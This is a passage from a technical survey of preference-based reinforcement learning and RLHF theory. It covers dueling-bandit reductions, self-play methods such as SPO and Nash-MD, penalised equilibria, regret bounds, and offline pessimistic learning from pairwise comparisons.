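Wang and colleagues' approach has a clear computational advantage only when preferences depend on the final state. In that case, the best reply to any opponent needs no memory, and efficient algorithms exist for tabular and linear MDPs. For preferences over whole trajectories, steps 1 and 2 of their algorithm search the same enormous set of policies as PbOP, along with all the surviving models. Wang and colleagues don't claim that this search is efficient. The advantage they claim here is that their results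 cover more environments, including some in which the learner can't observe the state directly.

### The loss of a fixed reward

The game preserves the entire preference function, including any cycles, and needs no baseline, link function or fitted reward. But unlike in a single-player problem with a fixed reward, each player's win-rate reward depends on the other's current policy, so it changes as the other learns.

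An algorithm that expects a fixed reward may never converge in this game. If the players in the running example take turns best-responding to each other's latest policy, they cycle endlessly from A to C to B and back to A. Wang and colleagues leave open whether another construction could reduce finding a von Neumann winner to standard single-player reinforcement learning.

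## Solving the game with learners built for adversarial rewards

One way to handle the preference game's changing rewards is to hold the opponent fixed long enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn. Another is to use an algorithm whose guarantee holds however the rewards change. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2018; first published in 2014) tries both on single-step tasks.

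### Three reductions for one-step tasks

Ailon and colleagues study dueling bandits. They assume that each option has a hidden utility u between 0 and 1 and that the link is linear, so M(y, y′) = (1 + u(y) − u(y′))/2. Regret is the best option's utility minus the average utility of the two chosen options, summed over rounds. All three reductions call an ordinary bandit algorithm, which picks one option per round and receives a number.

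Doubler splits the rounds into epochs, each twice as long as the one before, and keeps the opponent's strategy fixed within each epoch. The opponent picks the left-hand option by drawing at random from the right-hand choices of the previous epoch. A bandit algorithm, reset at the start of each epoch, picks the right-hand option and receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it maximises its win rate against that opponent. Doubler increases the bandit algorithm's regret over T rounds by a factor of log T if that regret grows as a power of log T, and by only a constant factor if it grows as a power of T.

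MultiSBM avoids the extra logarithm when the number of options is finite. It keeps a separate copy of the bandit algorithm for each option. The right option in one round becomes the left option in the next, and that option's copy picks the new right option. When the best option often appears on the left, its copy soon learns that no other option does as well against it, so it picks the best option again and keeps it on the left. The copies for the other options therefore add little to the regret. For large T, the total regret matches that of UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward.

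Neither proof covers circular preferences, and in the running example both algorithms follow the best-response cycle from A to C to B. MultiSBM ends up playing the three responses equally often, which leaves a duality gap of 0.13. Doubler spends twice as long on each response as on the one before, so its average play never converges. The duality gap of that average at the end of each epoch cycles through about 0.06, 0.29 and 0.14.

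In the third reduction, Sparring, both sides learn. One bandit algorithm picks the left option and another picks the right, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Ailon and colleagues conjectured that the regret is close to the combined regret of the two algorithms, but they couldn't prove it. They thought two algorithms learning against each other might get stuck in a poor state. This didn't happen in their experiments, where Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16 tests, each with six options and up to 32,000 rounds.

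The conjecture looks doubtful for some bandit algorithms. *Tsallis-INF* (2018), which introduces an algorithm of the same name, reports that the standard algorithms UCB and Thompson sampling can have almost linear regret in the kind of environment that each side of Sparring faces. That class of environments is broader than what two learners would produce, so the result doesn't refute the conjecture, but it is a good reason to choose the algorithms carefully.

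### Guarantees that hold for any rewards

An adversarial bandit algorithm is designed for rewards that an opponent may choose anew in every round. Its regret is the total reward of the best fixed option in hindsight minus its own total. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) contrasts two standard algorithms in this setting, UCB1 and Exp3. UCB1's guarantee allows regret proportional to the number of rounds T, while Exp3's regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors, so its average regret per round tends to zero.

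Ailon and colleagues noted that Sparring inherits the regret bounds of such algorithms, but left out the details. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, give a short argument that works for any preference table, even one that changes from round to round. Suppose the learners play a and b. Their rewards add up to 1, because one of them wins. If each had played some option k against the same opponent, their expected rewards would have added up to M(k, a) + M(k, b). Saha and Gaillard define the pair's regret against k as half the sum of

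M(k, a) + M(k, b) − 1

over all rounds, so its expected value is exactly half the sum of the two learners' regrets.

If both sides use Tsallis-INF with n options, this regret is at most 4√(nT) + 1. Dividing the regret by T gives the amount by which k's win rate against the learners' average play exceeds one half. The duality gap of that average play is twice this amount, so it is at most about 8√(n/T). In the running example, 19,200 comparisons are therefore enough for a gap of 0.1, if we also average over the learners' random choices.

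When a Condorcet winner exists, the same algorithm has much lower regret, without needing to know in advance that there is one. Its regret grows only as log T times the sum of 1/Δ over the other options, where Δ is how far the winner's probability of beating each option exceeds one half. Earlier bounds for this case contained either the square of the number of options or one over the square of the smallest margin. Saha and Gaillard also note that a single learner can play both sides with the same bound.

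The √n in the general bound is sometimes pessimistic. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe an algorithm, Sparse Sparring, that first eliminates options that can't be part of the von Neumann winner. If the winner is unique and uses only s options, the algorithm's regret is about √(sT) plus a constant that depends on the preferences. Small values of s may be common. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million preference tables from a web-search dataset and found that no von Neumann winner used more than five options, and most used one or three.

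### Adding context

Dudík and colleagues extended Sparring to tasks with context, such as choosing between search rankings for different users. A policy now maps each context to one of n actions, and the learner has a finite set Π of policies to choose from. Treating every policy as a separate option would make the regret grow at least linearly with the number of policies under earlier methods. Dudík and colleagues instead run two copies of Exp4.P, an adversarial bandit algorithm that treats policies as advisers and learns about many of them from a single result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most about

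√(nT ln(|Π|/δ)).

The first copy's average policy over m rounds then has a duality gap of at most about √(n ln(|Π|/δ)/m). For a billion policies, ln|Π| is only about 21, but each copy has to store and update a billion weights.

Two other algorithms in the same paper avoid this list. They collect comparisons between random pairs of actions, estimate the game from them, and solve it by repeatedly calling an ordinary classification algorithm. However, the number of comparisons grows with n² instead of n, and both algorithms make many calls. One makes about n⁶ ln(|Π|/δ)/ε⁴ calls, which is at least ten billion for ten actions and a gap of 0.1.

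### Adversarial MDPs

For tasks with several steps, Wang and colleagues replace the bandit algorithms with algorithms for adversarial MDPs. The transition probabilities are unknown but stay the same throughout. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. The learner chooses a policy.
2. An adversary chooses a reward function, which gives a reward for every state and action at every step.
3. The learner runs its policy and observes only the rewards along its own trajectory.

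Regret is defined as for bandits, but with expected rewards and with policies in place of options.

The reduction applies when evaluators judge only the final state. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a kitchen, where only the kitchen's final condition matters. Two learners play the two-copy game. The first receives the comparison result y (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), and the second receives 1 − y. Each learner assigns its reward to its last action before the final state and records zero for all earlier steps.

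Given the first learner's last state and action, the average value of y depends only on the transition probabilities and the second learner's policy. Each learner therefore acts as the adversary that sets the other's rewards. Since the best reply needs no memory here, low regret against memoryless policies is enough.

### From low regret to a small duality gap

Suppose each learner's regret over K episodes is at most βK^(1−c), where c is between 0 and 1. Let πₖ and μₖ be the first and second learners' policies in episode k. The average policy π̄ picks one of the πₖ at random before an episode and keeps it until the end, and μ̄ does the same with the μₖ. Let V be the average of M(πₖ, μₖ) over the K episodes.

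1. If the first learner had used a fixed policy π throughout, its average reward would have been M(π, μ̄). Its regret bound therefore gives V ≥ max over π of M(π, μ̄) − β/K^c.
2. The second learner's average reward is 1 − V, and a fixed policy π would have earned 1 − M(π̄, π). Its regret bound gives V ≤ min over π of M(π̄, π) + β/K^c.
3. Combining the two inequalities eliminates V and leaves max over π of M(π, μ̄) − min over π of M(π̄, π) ≤ 2β/K^c. The left-hand side is the duality gap of the pair (π̄, μ̄).
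4. Keeping only π̄ can double the gap, to at most 4β/K^c. This equals ε when K = (4β/ε)^(1/c).

If each regret bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The coin flip between the two players' policies avoids this doubling, so (2β/ε)^(1/c) episodes are enough. For learners with √K regret, that is a quarter as many as without the coin flip.

The proof uses the probabilities M(πₖ, μₖ), but the learners observe only y, which also depends on random transitions and the evaluator's answer. Wang and colleagues therefore define the reward of the last state and action as the average value of y. Each y is then that reward plus noise that averages zero, which the regret bound already allows for. This works because neither learner's policy in an episode depends on what the other draws in the same episode.

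Because Exp4.P's guarantee is about the rewards it actually receives, Dudík and colleagues imagine that every possible pair of actions has a comparison result in every round, although the evaluator judges only one pair. The regret bound then applies to these imagined results, which they must still relate to the true probabilities.

Azuma's inequality extends the usual bounds on averages to sequences in which each round may depend on the earlier ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, a fixed policy's number of wins over T rounds falls short of its expected number by at most √(T ln(1/δ)/2). For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 152 wins, or 1.5 percentage points. A bound that holds for a billion policies at once is 356 wins, or 3.6 points. The bound per round shrinks as 1/√T, as the average regret does, so sampling noise doesn't change the rate.

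### How many episodes the reduction needs

For tabular MDPs, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm with regret of about √(|S|²|A|H³K). Here c = 1/2 and β² = |S|²|A|H³, so a gap of ε takes about

|S|²|A|H³/ε²

episodes and the same number of comparisons. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 50 million before constants and logarithms. The bound for UCBVI-BF, which learns from a fixed reward, has |S| in place of |S|². *Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) gives the best tabular regret as H|S|√(|A|K), which would remove one factor of H, though the difference may come from how the papers count states.

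A linear MDP can have infinitely many states. Each state-action pair has d known features, and the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in them. The rewards in the game are automatically linear because the average value of y is an average over possible final states, weighted by transition probabilities that are linear in the features.

Wang and colleagues use an algorithm with regret of about dH²K^(6/7), so c is only 1/7 and the number of episodes is about d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷. With 10 features, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 10²⁸ episodes, and halving ε multiplies the number by 128. The reduction is efficient here only in that its running time is polynomial.

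Better algorithms have appeared since. *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) gave an algorithm with √K regret, the best possible rate, that is too slow to run, and an efficient one with K^(3/4) regret. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026) achieved √K regret in polynomial time. The table gives the history of efficient algorithms and what each rate would mean for the reduction.

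| Year | Regret grows as | Episodes grow as | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | K^(14/15) | 1/ε¹⁵ | × 32,768 |
| 2023 | K^(8/9) | 1/ε⁹ | × 512 |
| 2023 | K^(6/7) | 1/ε⁷ | × 128 |
| 2023 | K^(3/4) | 1/ε⁴ | × 16 |
| 2026 | K^(1/2) | 1/ε² | × 4 |

The 2026 algorithm represents each policy by its expected features at every step, a list of dH numbers. A policy's expected loss is linear in this list, so the problem becomes a bandit problem whose options are lists. The learner doesn't know which lists are achievable until it knows the transitions, so it starts with a set that is too large. Whenever it considers a list, it either finds a mixture of policies whose expected features are close to that list or cuts the list out of the set.

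Its regret is about d⁵H^(9/2)√K, which would give d¹⁰H⁹/ε² episodes. In the example above, that is 10²¹ instead of 10²⁸, still far too many to run. The conversion from regret to episodes is also not fully justified, because both papers bound the expected regret against an adversary who fixes all the rewards before the first episode. In the game, the opponent reacts to what the learner has done, and Wang and colleagues' theorem requires a bound that holds with high probability.

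### When evaluators judge the whole trajectory

Suppose evaluators also care whether the robot bumped into anything on the way. Two trajectories can then end with the same state and action but have different chances of winning. The average value of y for that last state and action depends on how the robot usually gets there, which depends on the learner's policy. The regret bounds no longer apply, because an adversarial MDP requires a reward function that stays the same whichever policy the learner uses in that episode.

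Adding the full history to the state would restore such a reward function, but it would make the state space enormous. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a fixed starting state, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ histories. Using that number for |S| raises the tabular bound from 50 million episodes to about 2 × 10³⁶. A better algorithm can't remove the dependence on |S| altogether. *Beating Adversarial Low-Rank MDPs with Unknown Transition and Bandit Feedback* (Liu, 2024) shows that regret must grow polynomially with the number of states if rewards have no structure and the learner sees only those it receives.

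When evaluators care about only a few things, the learner can track a short summary of the history instead of the full history, which keeps the bound much smaller. For example, recording whether the robot has bumped into anything doubles the number of states, which quadruples the bound to 200 million.

For a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the state is the text so far. The final state contains the whole response, so preferences always depend only on the final state. But each possible history is therefore a separate state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so a tabular bound is useless.

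Preferences over trajectories are also easier to handle when they depend on totals. In the earlier model, M(τ, τ′) is one half plus a weighted sum of products of features. If each feature is a total over the steps, such as water delivered or time taken, the win probability against any given opponent is a sum with one term per step, even if the preferences are circular. The learner observes only the overall result, but the 2026 algorithm needs only the total loss of each episode. It might therefore extend the reduction to these preferences, although its theorem assumes exact totals and losses fixed in advance.

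### Why the result is an average policy

Regret is a total over all episodes, so it doesn't limit how badly the learner can do in any one of them. In the running example, the first learner could use the policy "always play A" in a third of the episodes, "always play B" in a sixth and "always play C" in half. The average policy would be the von Neumann winner, with a gap of zero. But each policy the learner used has a gap of at least 0.2, and a developer who kept only the last one might get "always play B", whose gap is 0.6.

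Using the average policy requires storing every policy from training, or 50 million in the tabular example. Wang and colleagues show how to replace them with one policy in a tabular MDP. The developer runs the average policy for N more episodes, counts how often it takes each action in each state at each step, and builds a policy with the same frequencies. This needs no further comparisons. The new policy reaches each final state about as often as the average policy does. If the average policy's gap is at most ε, the new policy's gap is at most 2ε.

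Their lemma gives N as about |S||A|/ε², but the proof requires an error of at most ε/(2H) at each step, which takes about H² times as many episodes. In the example, that means 500,000 episodes instead of 5,000, which is still only 1% of the training episodes. The method relies on visiting every state often enough to count actions, so it doesn't work for a language model, where the same text rarely comes up twice.

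## Self-play with a single learner

The reductions in the previous section train two learners against each other. The preference game is symmetric, so both learners face the same problem and one may be redundant. Wang and colleagues left open whether standard single-player reinforcement learning could find a von Neumann winner. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) showed that one learner is enough if it can handle a reward that changes while it learns.

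### Playing against its own samples

Their method is self-play preference optimisation (SPO). In each round, the current policy π produces several outputs, evaluators or a preference model compare them in pairs, and each output's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. For example, eight responses to a prompt make 28 pairs, and each response's reward is its win rate against the other seven. On average, this reward equals M(y, π), the win-rate reward with the learner's own policy as the opponent.

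A single agent that controls both sides of the game fails because it learns to pick a weak opponent. SPO avoids this by treating the opponent as fixed during each update, so the learner gains nothing from making the opponent worse. The average reward is always one half, since every policy beats itself half the time, so developers can't use it to track progress.

One learner is enough for self-play. If two copies of the same algorithm start from the same policy and play each other, each output earns the same reward on either side, by the sum rule. The copies therefore make the same update and have identical policies in every round, as long as they share any random choices the algorithm makes, so a developer can delete one of them.

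The regret argument from the previous section then applies. If the learner's regret after T rounds is Reg(T), its average policy has a duality gap of at most 2Reg(T)/T. Both sides have the same average policy, so keeping only one average does not double the gap, as it could with two different learners. Saha and Gaillard had already noted that one learner could play both sides in their bandit algorithm. Swamy and colleagues' theorem covers any algorithm with low regret on changing linear losses. The theorem assumes exact win rates, but for a finite set of policies they also prove that one comparison per round is enough to shrink the gap as 1/√T.

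SPO also handles preferences over whole trajectories, which the adversarial-MDP reduction could not. The theoretical version runs a separate no-regret learner at every possible history. After T rounds, the gap is at most 4H√(ln|A|/T), where H is the number of steps and |A| the number of actions. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, and with 10 steps and 5 actions, about 260,000 rounds give a gap of 0.1. The difficulty is now the work in each round, which needs exact win rates and an update at every history. The earlier example with 10 states had about 2 × 10¹⁵ histories.

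The gap can shrink as 1/T instead if one policy clearly beats all the others and its smallest margin is at least as large as the margin between any two of the others. Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 1 and −1 violate this condition, because the best option beats the second 73% of the time but the second beats the third 88% of the time.

### Experiments with difficult preferences

For their experiments, Swamy and colleagues simplified the algorithm. The learner compares each new trajectory with a queue of recent ones, usually 10 to 100, and divides the resulting win rate equally among the trajectory's steps as rewards. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on these rewards. The baseline trained the same algorithm on a reward model that it kept updating with new comparisons. In both cases a program, rather than human evaluators, supplied the preferences.

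The first test had three options with circular preferences, like the running example. Over 50 million steps, SPO's average choices came very close to the von Neumann winner for a range of preference tables. The reward-model baseline typically settled on a single option. Updating the reward model more often made training unstable, although frequent enough updates should in principle help, because a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the current policy's samples ranks them by their win rates against that policy.

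A second test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat plane. A trajectory lost to any other that ended within 45 degrees ahead of it around the origin, and ending farther out was better up to a radius of 10. By symmetry, the winner should spread its endpoints evenly around the circle. SPO did so only on average over training, because its policy kept moving around the circle. The preference code printed in the paper breaks the sum rule, since two trajectories that end on opposite sides beyond the radius of 10 get scores of 1.0 and 0.3 against each other, which add up to more than 1. The symmetry theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover this test.

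Noisy preferences were harder for SPO. The program reversed each comparison with a fixed probability ε, which multiplies every margin by 1 − 2ε and leaves the von Neumann winner unchanged. Reversing 20% of the answers shrinks the margins to 60% of their original size. SPO did about as well as the baseline on some robot-control tasks and noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's reward model, which averages out noise across many comparisons. Without noise, when the preferences followed a true reward, SPO matched or beat the baseline on most tasks using 1 million comparisons instead of 2.5 million.

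In the last test, the goal was to collect as much reward as possible over an episode while keeping the reward in the final quarter below a limit. A policy that stays under the limit in every quarter earns at most four times the limit. SPO consistently exceeded that total by collecting more reward earlier in the episode, while the baseline often struggled to do so. The baseline's reward model scored each step separately. A model that scored whole trajectories could have represented this preference, so the result shows a weakness of step-by-step rewards, not of scalar rewards in general.

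### A reward that moves with the policy

The main problem with self-play is that it can cycle, as the circling robot illustrates. In the running example, an ordinary solver that fully optimises each new reward repeats the best-response cycle from A to C to B forever.

Smaller steps don't fix this by themselves. A standard no-regret update multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηr), where r is the response's current win-rate reward and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the running example, the von Neumann winner π* has a win rate of exactly one half against any policy, and the learner's policy has the same win rate against itself. To first order in η, an update therefore leaves the divergence KL(π*, π) unchanged. But because the exponential function curves upwards, each update increases the divergence slightly, so the learner moves further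 from the winner unless it starts exactly there.

The average policy still converges, because the regret bound concerns the average. Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, also uses averaging during training. Each new policy is a best response to the even mixture of all earlier ones, and Munos and colleagues note that this mixture converges to an equilibrium in constant-sum games. Both approaches require the developer to keep many past policies, which takes substantial resources for a language model. Averaging the models' parameters takes fewer resources, but it only approximates a mixture of their policies. SPO's practical version instead returns the single policy that does best on validation data, but when every fixed response loses to another, that policy may be far from the winner.

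### The penalised equilibrium as a fixed point

A penalty for leaving a reference policy π_ref changes the game in a useful way. The first player now maximises

M(π, π′) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π′, π_ref),

and the second player minimises it. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π*. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players favour better replies without always choosing the best one.

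From either player's point of view, the opponent's penalty is a constant. The best reply to π* therefore solves an ordinary problem with a fixed reward M(y, π*) and a KL penalty, as in IPO. Since π* is its own best reply,

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(M(y, π*)/τ).

This makes the equilibrium a fixed point, meaning that it is the optimal policy when the reward is the win rate against that same policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that it has the same form as the optimal policy for a scalar reward between 0 and 1.

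In the running example, a fixed reward can single out the mixed winner only if there is a penalty. With the penalty, such a reward exists even though the preferences are circular, but computing it requires knowing the equilibrium.

With a uniform reference policy, the equilibria in the running example are:

| Penalty τ | A | B | C | Duality gap without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 0.13 |
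| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.197 | 0.366 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0.487 | 0.006 |
| none | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0 |

A weaker penalty (smaller τ) brings the equilibrium closer to the von Neumann winner. The equilibrium wins at least a fraction 1/2 − τ KL(π, π_ref) of its comparisons with any policy π. This guarantee is weak against policies that favor responses the reference model almost never gives, because their KL divergence from the reference model is large.

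The obvious way to find a fixed point is to solve the penalised problem against the current policy, replace the policy with the solution and repeat. In the running example, this converges when τ = 0.2, but when τ = 0.05 the policy keeps cycling through A, C and B, much as it does without a penalty.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, takes smaller steps and plays against a slightly different opponent. Each round works as follows:

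1. Mix the current policy πₜ with the reference to get an opponent πₜ′, which gives y a probability proportional to πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Set the reward of each response to M(y, πₜ′).
3. Choose the next policy to maximise η times its average reward minus its KL divergence from πₜ′.

Step 3 is an ordinary scalar-reward problem because the opponent and the reward stay fixed while the learner solves it. Its solution is proportional to πₜ′(y) e^(ηM(y, πₜ′)). Nash-MD therefore replaces one game with a sequence of problems that standard RLHF solves.

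The last policy converges, so there is no need to average. The proof shows that

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, πₜ) + 2η².

The 2η² term accounts for the overshoot that drives plain self-play outwards. Mixing in the reference policy pulls the policy back through the factor 1 − ητ. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/t, this pull outweighs the overshoot, and the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds. The opponent also approaches the current policy, because the reference's share of the mixture is ητ, which shrinks with η.

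This is the closest answer so far to Wang and colleagues' question. For one-step problems, solving a sequence of standard single-player problems finds the penalised equilibrium, which is close to the von Neumann winner when the penalty is weak. However, halving the penalty strength τ quadruples the bound on the number of rounds.

For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact solution of step 3 with gradient updates and fix the reference model's share of the mixture at β. The model plays against itself when β = 0 and against only the reference model when β = 1.

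The equilibrium depends less on the policy that generated the data, but *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that drawing opponents from closer to that policy may also have benefits. With β fixed, training no longer exactly targets the equilibrium, because the opponent never becomes the policy being trained.

Munos and colleagues tested the trained models on summarising text, using a large language model, PaLM 2, to compare their summaries. The model with β = 0.125 beat every other model, including one trained with standard RLHF (60%) and one trained by pure self-play (59%). The model with β = 1 lost to the RLHF model 85% of the time. It also beat the reference model less often than the pure self-play model did (94% compared with 98%), even though it was trained only to do that. Training against a weak opponent therefore seems to have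 made learning harder, as well as giving the model the wrong objective. The comparison with RLHF is less informative, because the two methods used different learned models of preference and the researchers had not tuned the settings.

### Conversations with many turns

The quality of a reply can depend on what happens later in the conversation. For example, a chatbot that asks for more details may seem unhelpful until the user answers. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024) therefore have evaluators compare only complete conversations.

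Their algorithm, MTPO, gives each possible reply a value equal to the probability that the finished conversation will beat one by the opponent, minus the expected KL penalties from that turn on. The learner continues from the current turn, but the opponent's conversation starts from the beginning, since a good conversation should also beat those that never reach this point. Shani and colleagues prove that improving the policy separately at each turn with these values improves the whole policy, so each turn can be treated as a small scalar-reward problem.

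MTPO plays against the current policy instead of Nash-MD's mixture, and its last policy also converges to the penalised equilibrium. But Munos and colleagues point out that MTPO's convergence speed depends on the inverse of the reference policy's smallest nonzero probability, which is enormous for a language model. Nash-MD's bound doesn't have this factor, though it applies only to single responses.

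Shani and colleagues tested a version of MTPO on simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, where there was no explicit reward. It outperformed single-turn methods and a multi-turn version of RLHF. In a second task, a car dealer tried to obtain a high sale price. MTPO did as well as reinforcement learning that used the price as its reward, although MTPO was trained only on judgments of which of two conversations was better.

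### Learning the preferences during self-play

The convergence results for Nash-MD and MTPO assume that the learner can calculate win rates. More recent work studies how many comparisons the learner needs when it must also learn the preferences. In a simple method from Wu and colleagues, the learner fits a preference function to the comparisons so far, plays the penalised equilibrium of that function, and compares the result with a response from the reference policy. The regret, which sums how far each policy falls short against its strongest opponent in the penalised game, grows only as log T, whereas the earlier bound grew as √T.

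The method needs no deliberate exploration because the penalty keeps every possible equilibrium close to the reference. Each response's equilibrium probability is within a factor of e^(1/τ) of its reference probability, so samples from the reference eventually cover the responses an equilibrium is likely to produce. However, the same factor appears in the regret bound, and it is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ for τ = 0.01.

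Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that regret grows slowly with any strongly convex penalty, not just the KL penalty. Their argument again uses the symmetry of the game. Every estimate of the preferences correctly gives a policy a 50% chance against itself, so estimation errors matter only to the extent that the policy and its strongest opponent differ. The penalty keeps these two policies close when the gap is small, so the bound on the gap shrinks with the square of the estimation error.

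Their regret bound grows as (log T)²/τ, without the exponential factor, but it assumes that preferences depend on products of known features of the two responses and that the available responses cover those features well.

Without such coverage, self-play may never sample the responses it needs. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* analyses INPO, a self-play method that trains directly on pairs of responses without estimating each one's win rate. In one constructed example with τ = 0.01, INPO's duality gap has a 90% chance of staying above a fixed constant throughout the first 1.8 billion samples. The paper proposes ENPO, which brings back a second policy to find opponents that expose poorly explored parts of the game, and compares its responses with those of earlier policies. This removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ. A practical version also outperformed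 the RLHF and self-play baselines in training Llama 3 8B with the same amount of computation.

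## Offline guarantees that survive when a scalar reward exists

An offline learner has only the N comparisons in its dataset, so it cannot use self-play, which needs new comparisons throughout training because the opponent keeps changing. It also cannot use the Preference-to-Reward interface, which *Optimal Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes as a result for online learning. The interface chooses which trajectories evaluators compare with its baseline. A dataset contains such a comparison only if someone already made it, and long responses from a language model almost never recur.

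In a middle case, the trajectories are fixed but the learner can still choose which pairs evaluators compare. For this case, *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a bound on the number of comparisons that grows as 1/ε², the same rate as when the learner knows the environment. The rest of this discussion concerns learners that can't choose either the trajectories or the comparisons.

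In the earlier result for numerical rewards, a pessimistic learner's loss relative to a target policy π* is at most about √(C/N), where C measures how well the data cover π*. If π* is the policy that produced the data, C is 1, so the learner is unlikely to do much worse than that policy. A learner can get the same guarantee from preference data either by estimating a hidden reward or by using the win rate against the data policy.

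### Fitting a reward and planning for the worst

When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the usual first step is maximum likelihood, which finds the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. Choosing the policy with the highest fitted reward can then fail no matter how large the dataset is, as it can with numerical rewards.

If an action appears in only one comparison and happens to beat the best action, its fitted reward rises as high as the model allows, and a learner that maximizes fitted reward picks it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a problem with four actions in which this learner's expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons N > 1. On the same problem, a pessimistic rule's loss shrinks as 1/√N.

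The loss is at most the fitted reward's error on the target policy plus its error on the learned policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the second error is hard to control, because the learned policy depends on the same data as the fitted reward. The learner tends to choose policies whose rewards it has overestimated.

Zhu and colleagues analyse a pessimistic rule for rewards that are linear in known features. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to any set of candidate rewards, including rewards that depend on a whole trajectory. If the transitions are known, their method has three steps:

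1. Fit a reward by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every candidate reward that explains the comparisons almost as well as the fitted one.
3. For each policy, find the surviving reward that gives it the smallest advantage over a reference policy. Choose the policy for which this smallest advantage is largest.

With high probability, the true reward is among those kept in step 2. The learned policy's true advantage is then at least its smallest advantage under any of those rewards, which is at least the target policy's smallest advantage. So the loss is at most the amount by which step 3 underestimates the target policy, and this bound doesn't include the error on the learned policy.

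Where the surviving rewards disagree about a trajectory, the online interface asks evaluators, while this method assumes the worst.

### Why only differences need coverage

Step 3 subtracts the reference policy's reward because comparisons can't determine the reward of a single action. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions, whose rewards are w₁ + w₂ and w₁. Every comparison between them depends only on w₂, so the data leave w₁ completely uncertain. A learner that takes the worst case for each action separately faces an enormous penalty on both. If it first subtracts the second action's reward, it only has to compare w₂ with zero, which it may be able to do very accurately from the data.

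Zhan and colleagues build this into their measure of coverage. For each candidate reward, they divide its error on the average difference in reward between the target and reference policies by its typical error on the pairs in the dataset. The square of the largest such ratio serves as C. It is never larger than the maximum ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data, provided that the reference policy produced the other side of each pair. It can be much smaller if the candidate rewards share a simple structure.

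Their theorem bounds the loss by a constant times

(1/α) × √(C ln(|R|/δ)/N),

where α is again the smallest slope of the link function and |R| is the number of candidate rewards. This has the same dependence on C and N as the benchmark. The additional cost is 1/α, or 1/α² in the number of comparisons, as with the online interface.

If the target is the reference policy, its advantage is zero under every candidate reward, so C is zero. As long as the true reward is not eliminated in step 2, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference policy. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the data policy as the reference.

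### What judging whole trajectories costs

In ordinary offline learning, the data need to cover the target policy's actions at each step, though not necessarily in one trajectory. When evaluators judge whole trajectories, covering each step may not be enough. If the data policy takes the right action half the time at each of 10 steps, the coverage coefficient per step is 2. But the complete sequence appears about once in 1,024 trajectories, so the coefficient per trajectory is 1,024.

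Zhan and colleagues prove that the difference is sometimes unavoidable. In the simplest version of their example, a learner chooses left or right twice, and one direction earns a reward of 1 each time it is chosen. The dataset contains only the first two sequences below, in equal proportions.

| Sequence | Total if left is good | Total if right is good |
|---|---|---|
| left, right | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 1 |
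| left, left | 2 | 0 |
| right, right | 0 | 2 |

The two recorded sequences tie in both cases, so no number of comparisons reveals which direction is good. Any sequence's totals in the two cases add up to 2, while the best policy earns 2 in each case, so any learner must fall at least 1 short of the best policy in one of them. Yet each direction appears half the time at each step, and a learner that saw the reward for each step would need only one trajectory.

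A second lower bound shows that when C measures coverage of whole trajectories, the loss must sometimes be about √((C − 1)/N). This nearly matches the upper bound when N is large.

These results allow very flexible rewards. Suppose instead that the learner knows a trajectory's reward is some unknown weight times its number of left turns. If the dataset also compares "left, right" with "right, right", the learner can infer the weight from the answers and then calculate the reward of "left, left", which the dataset still doesn't contain.

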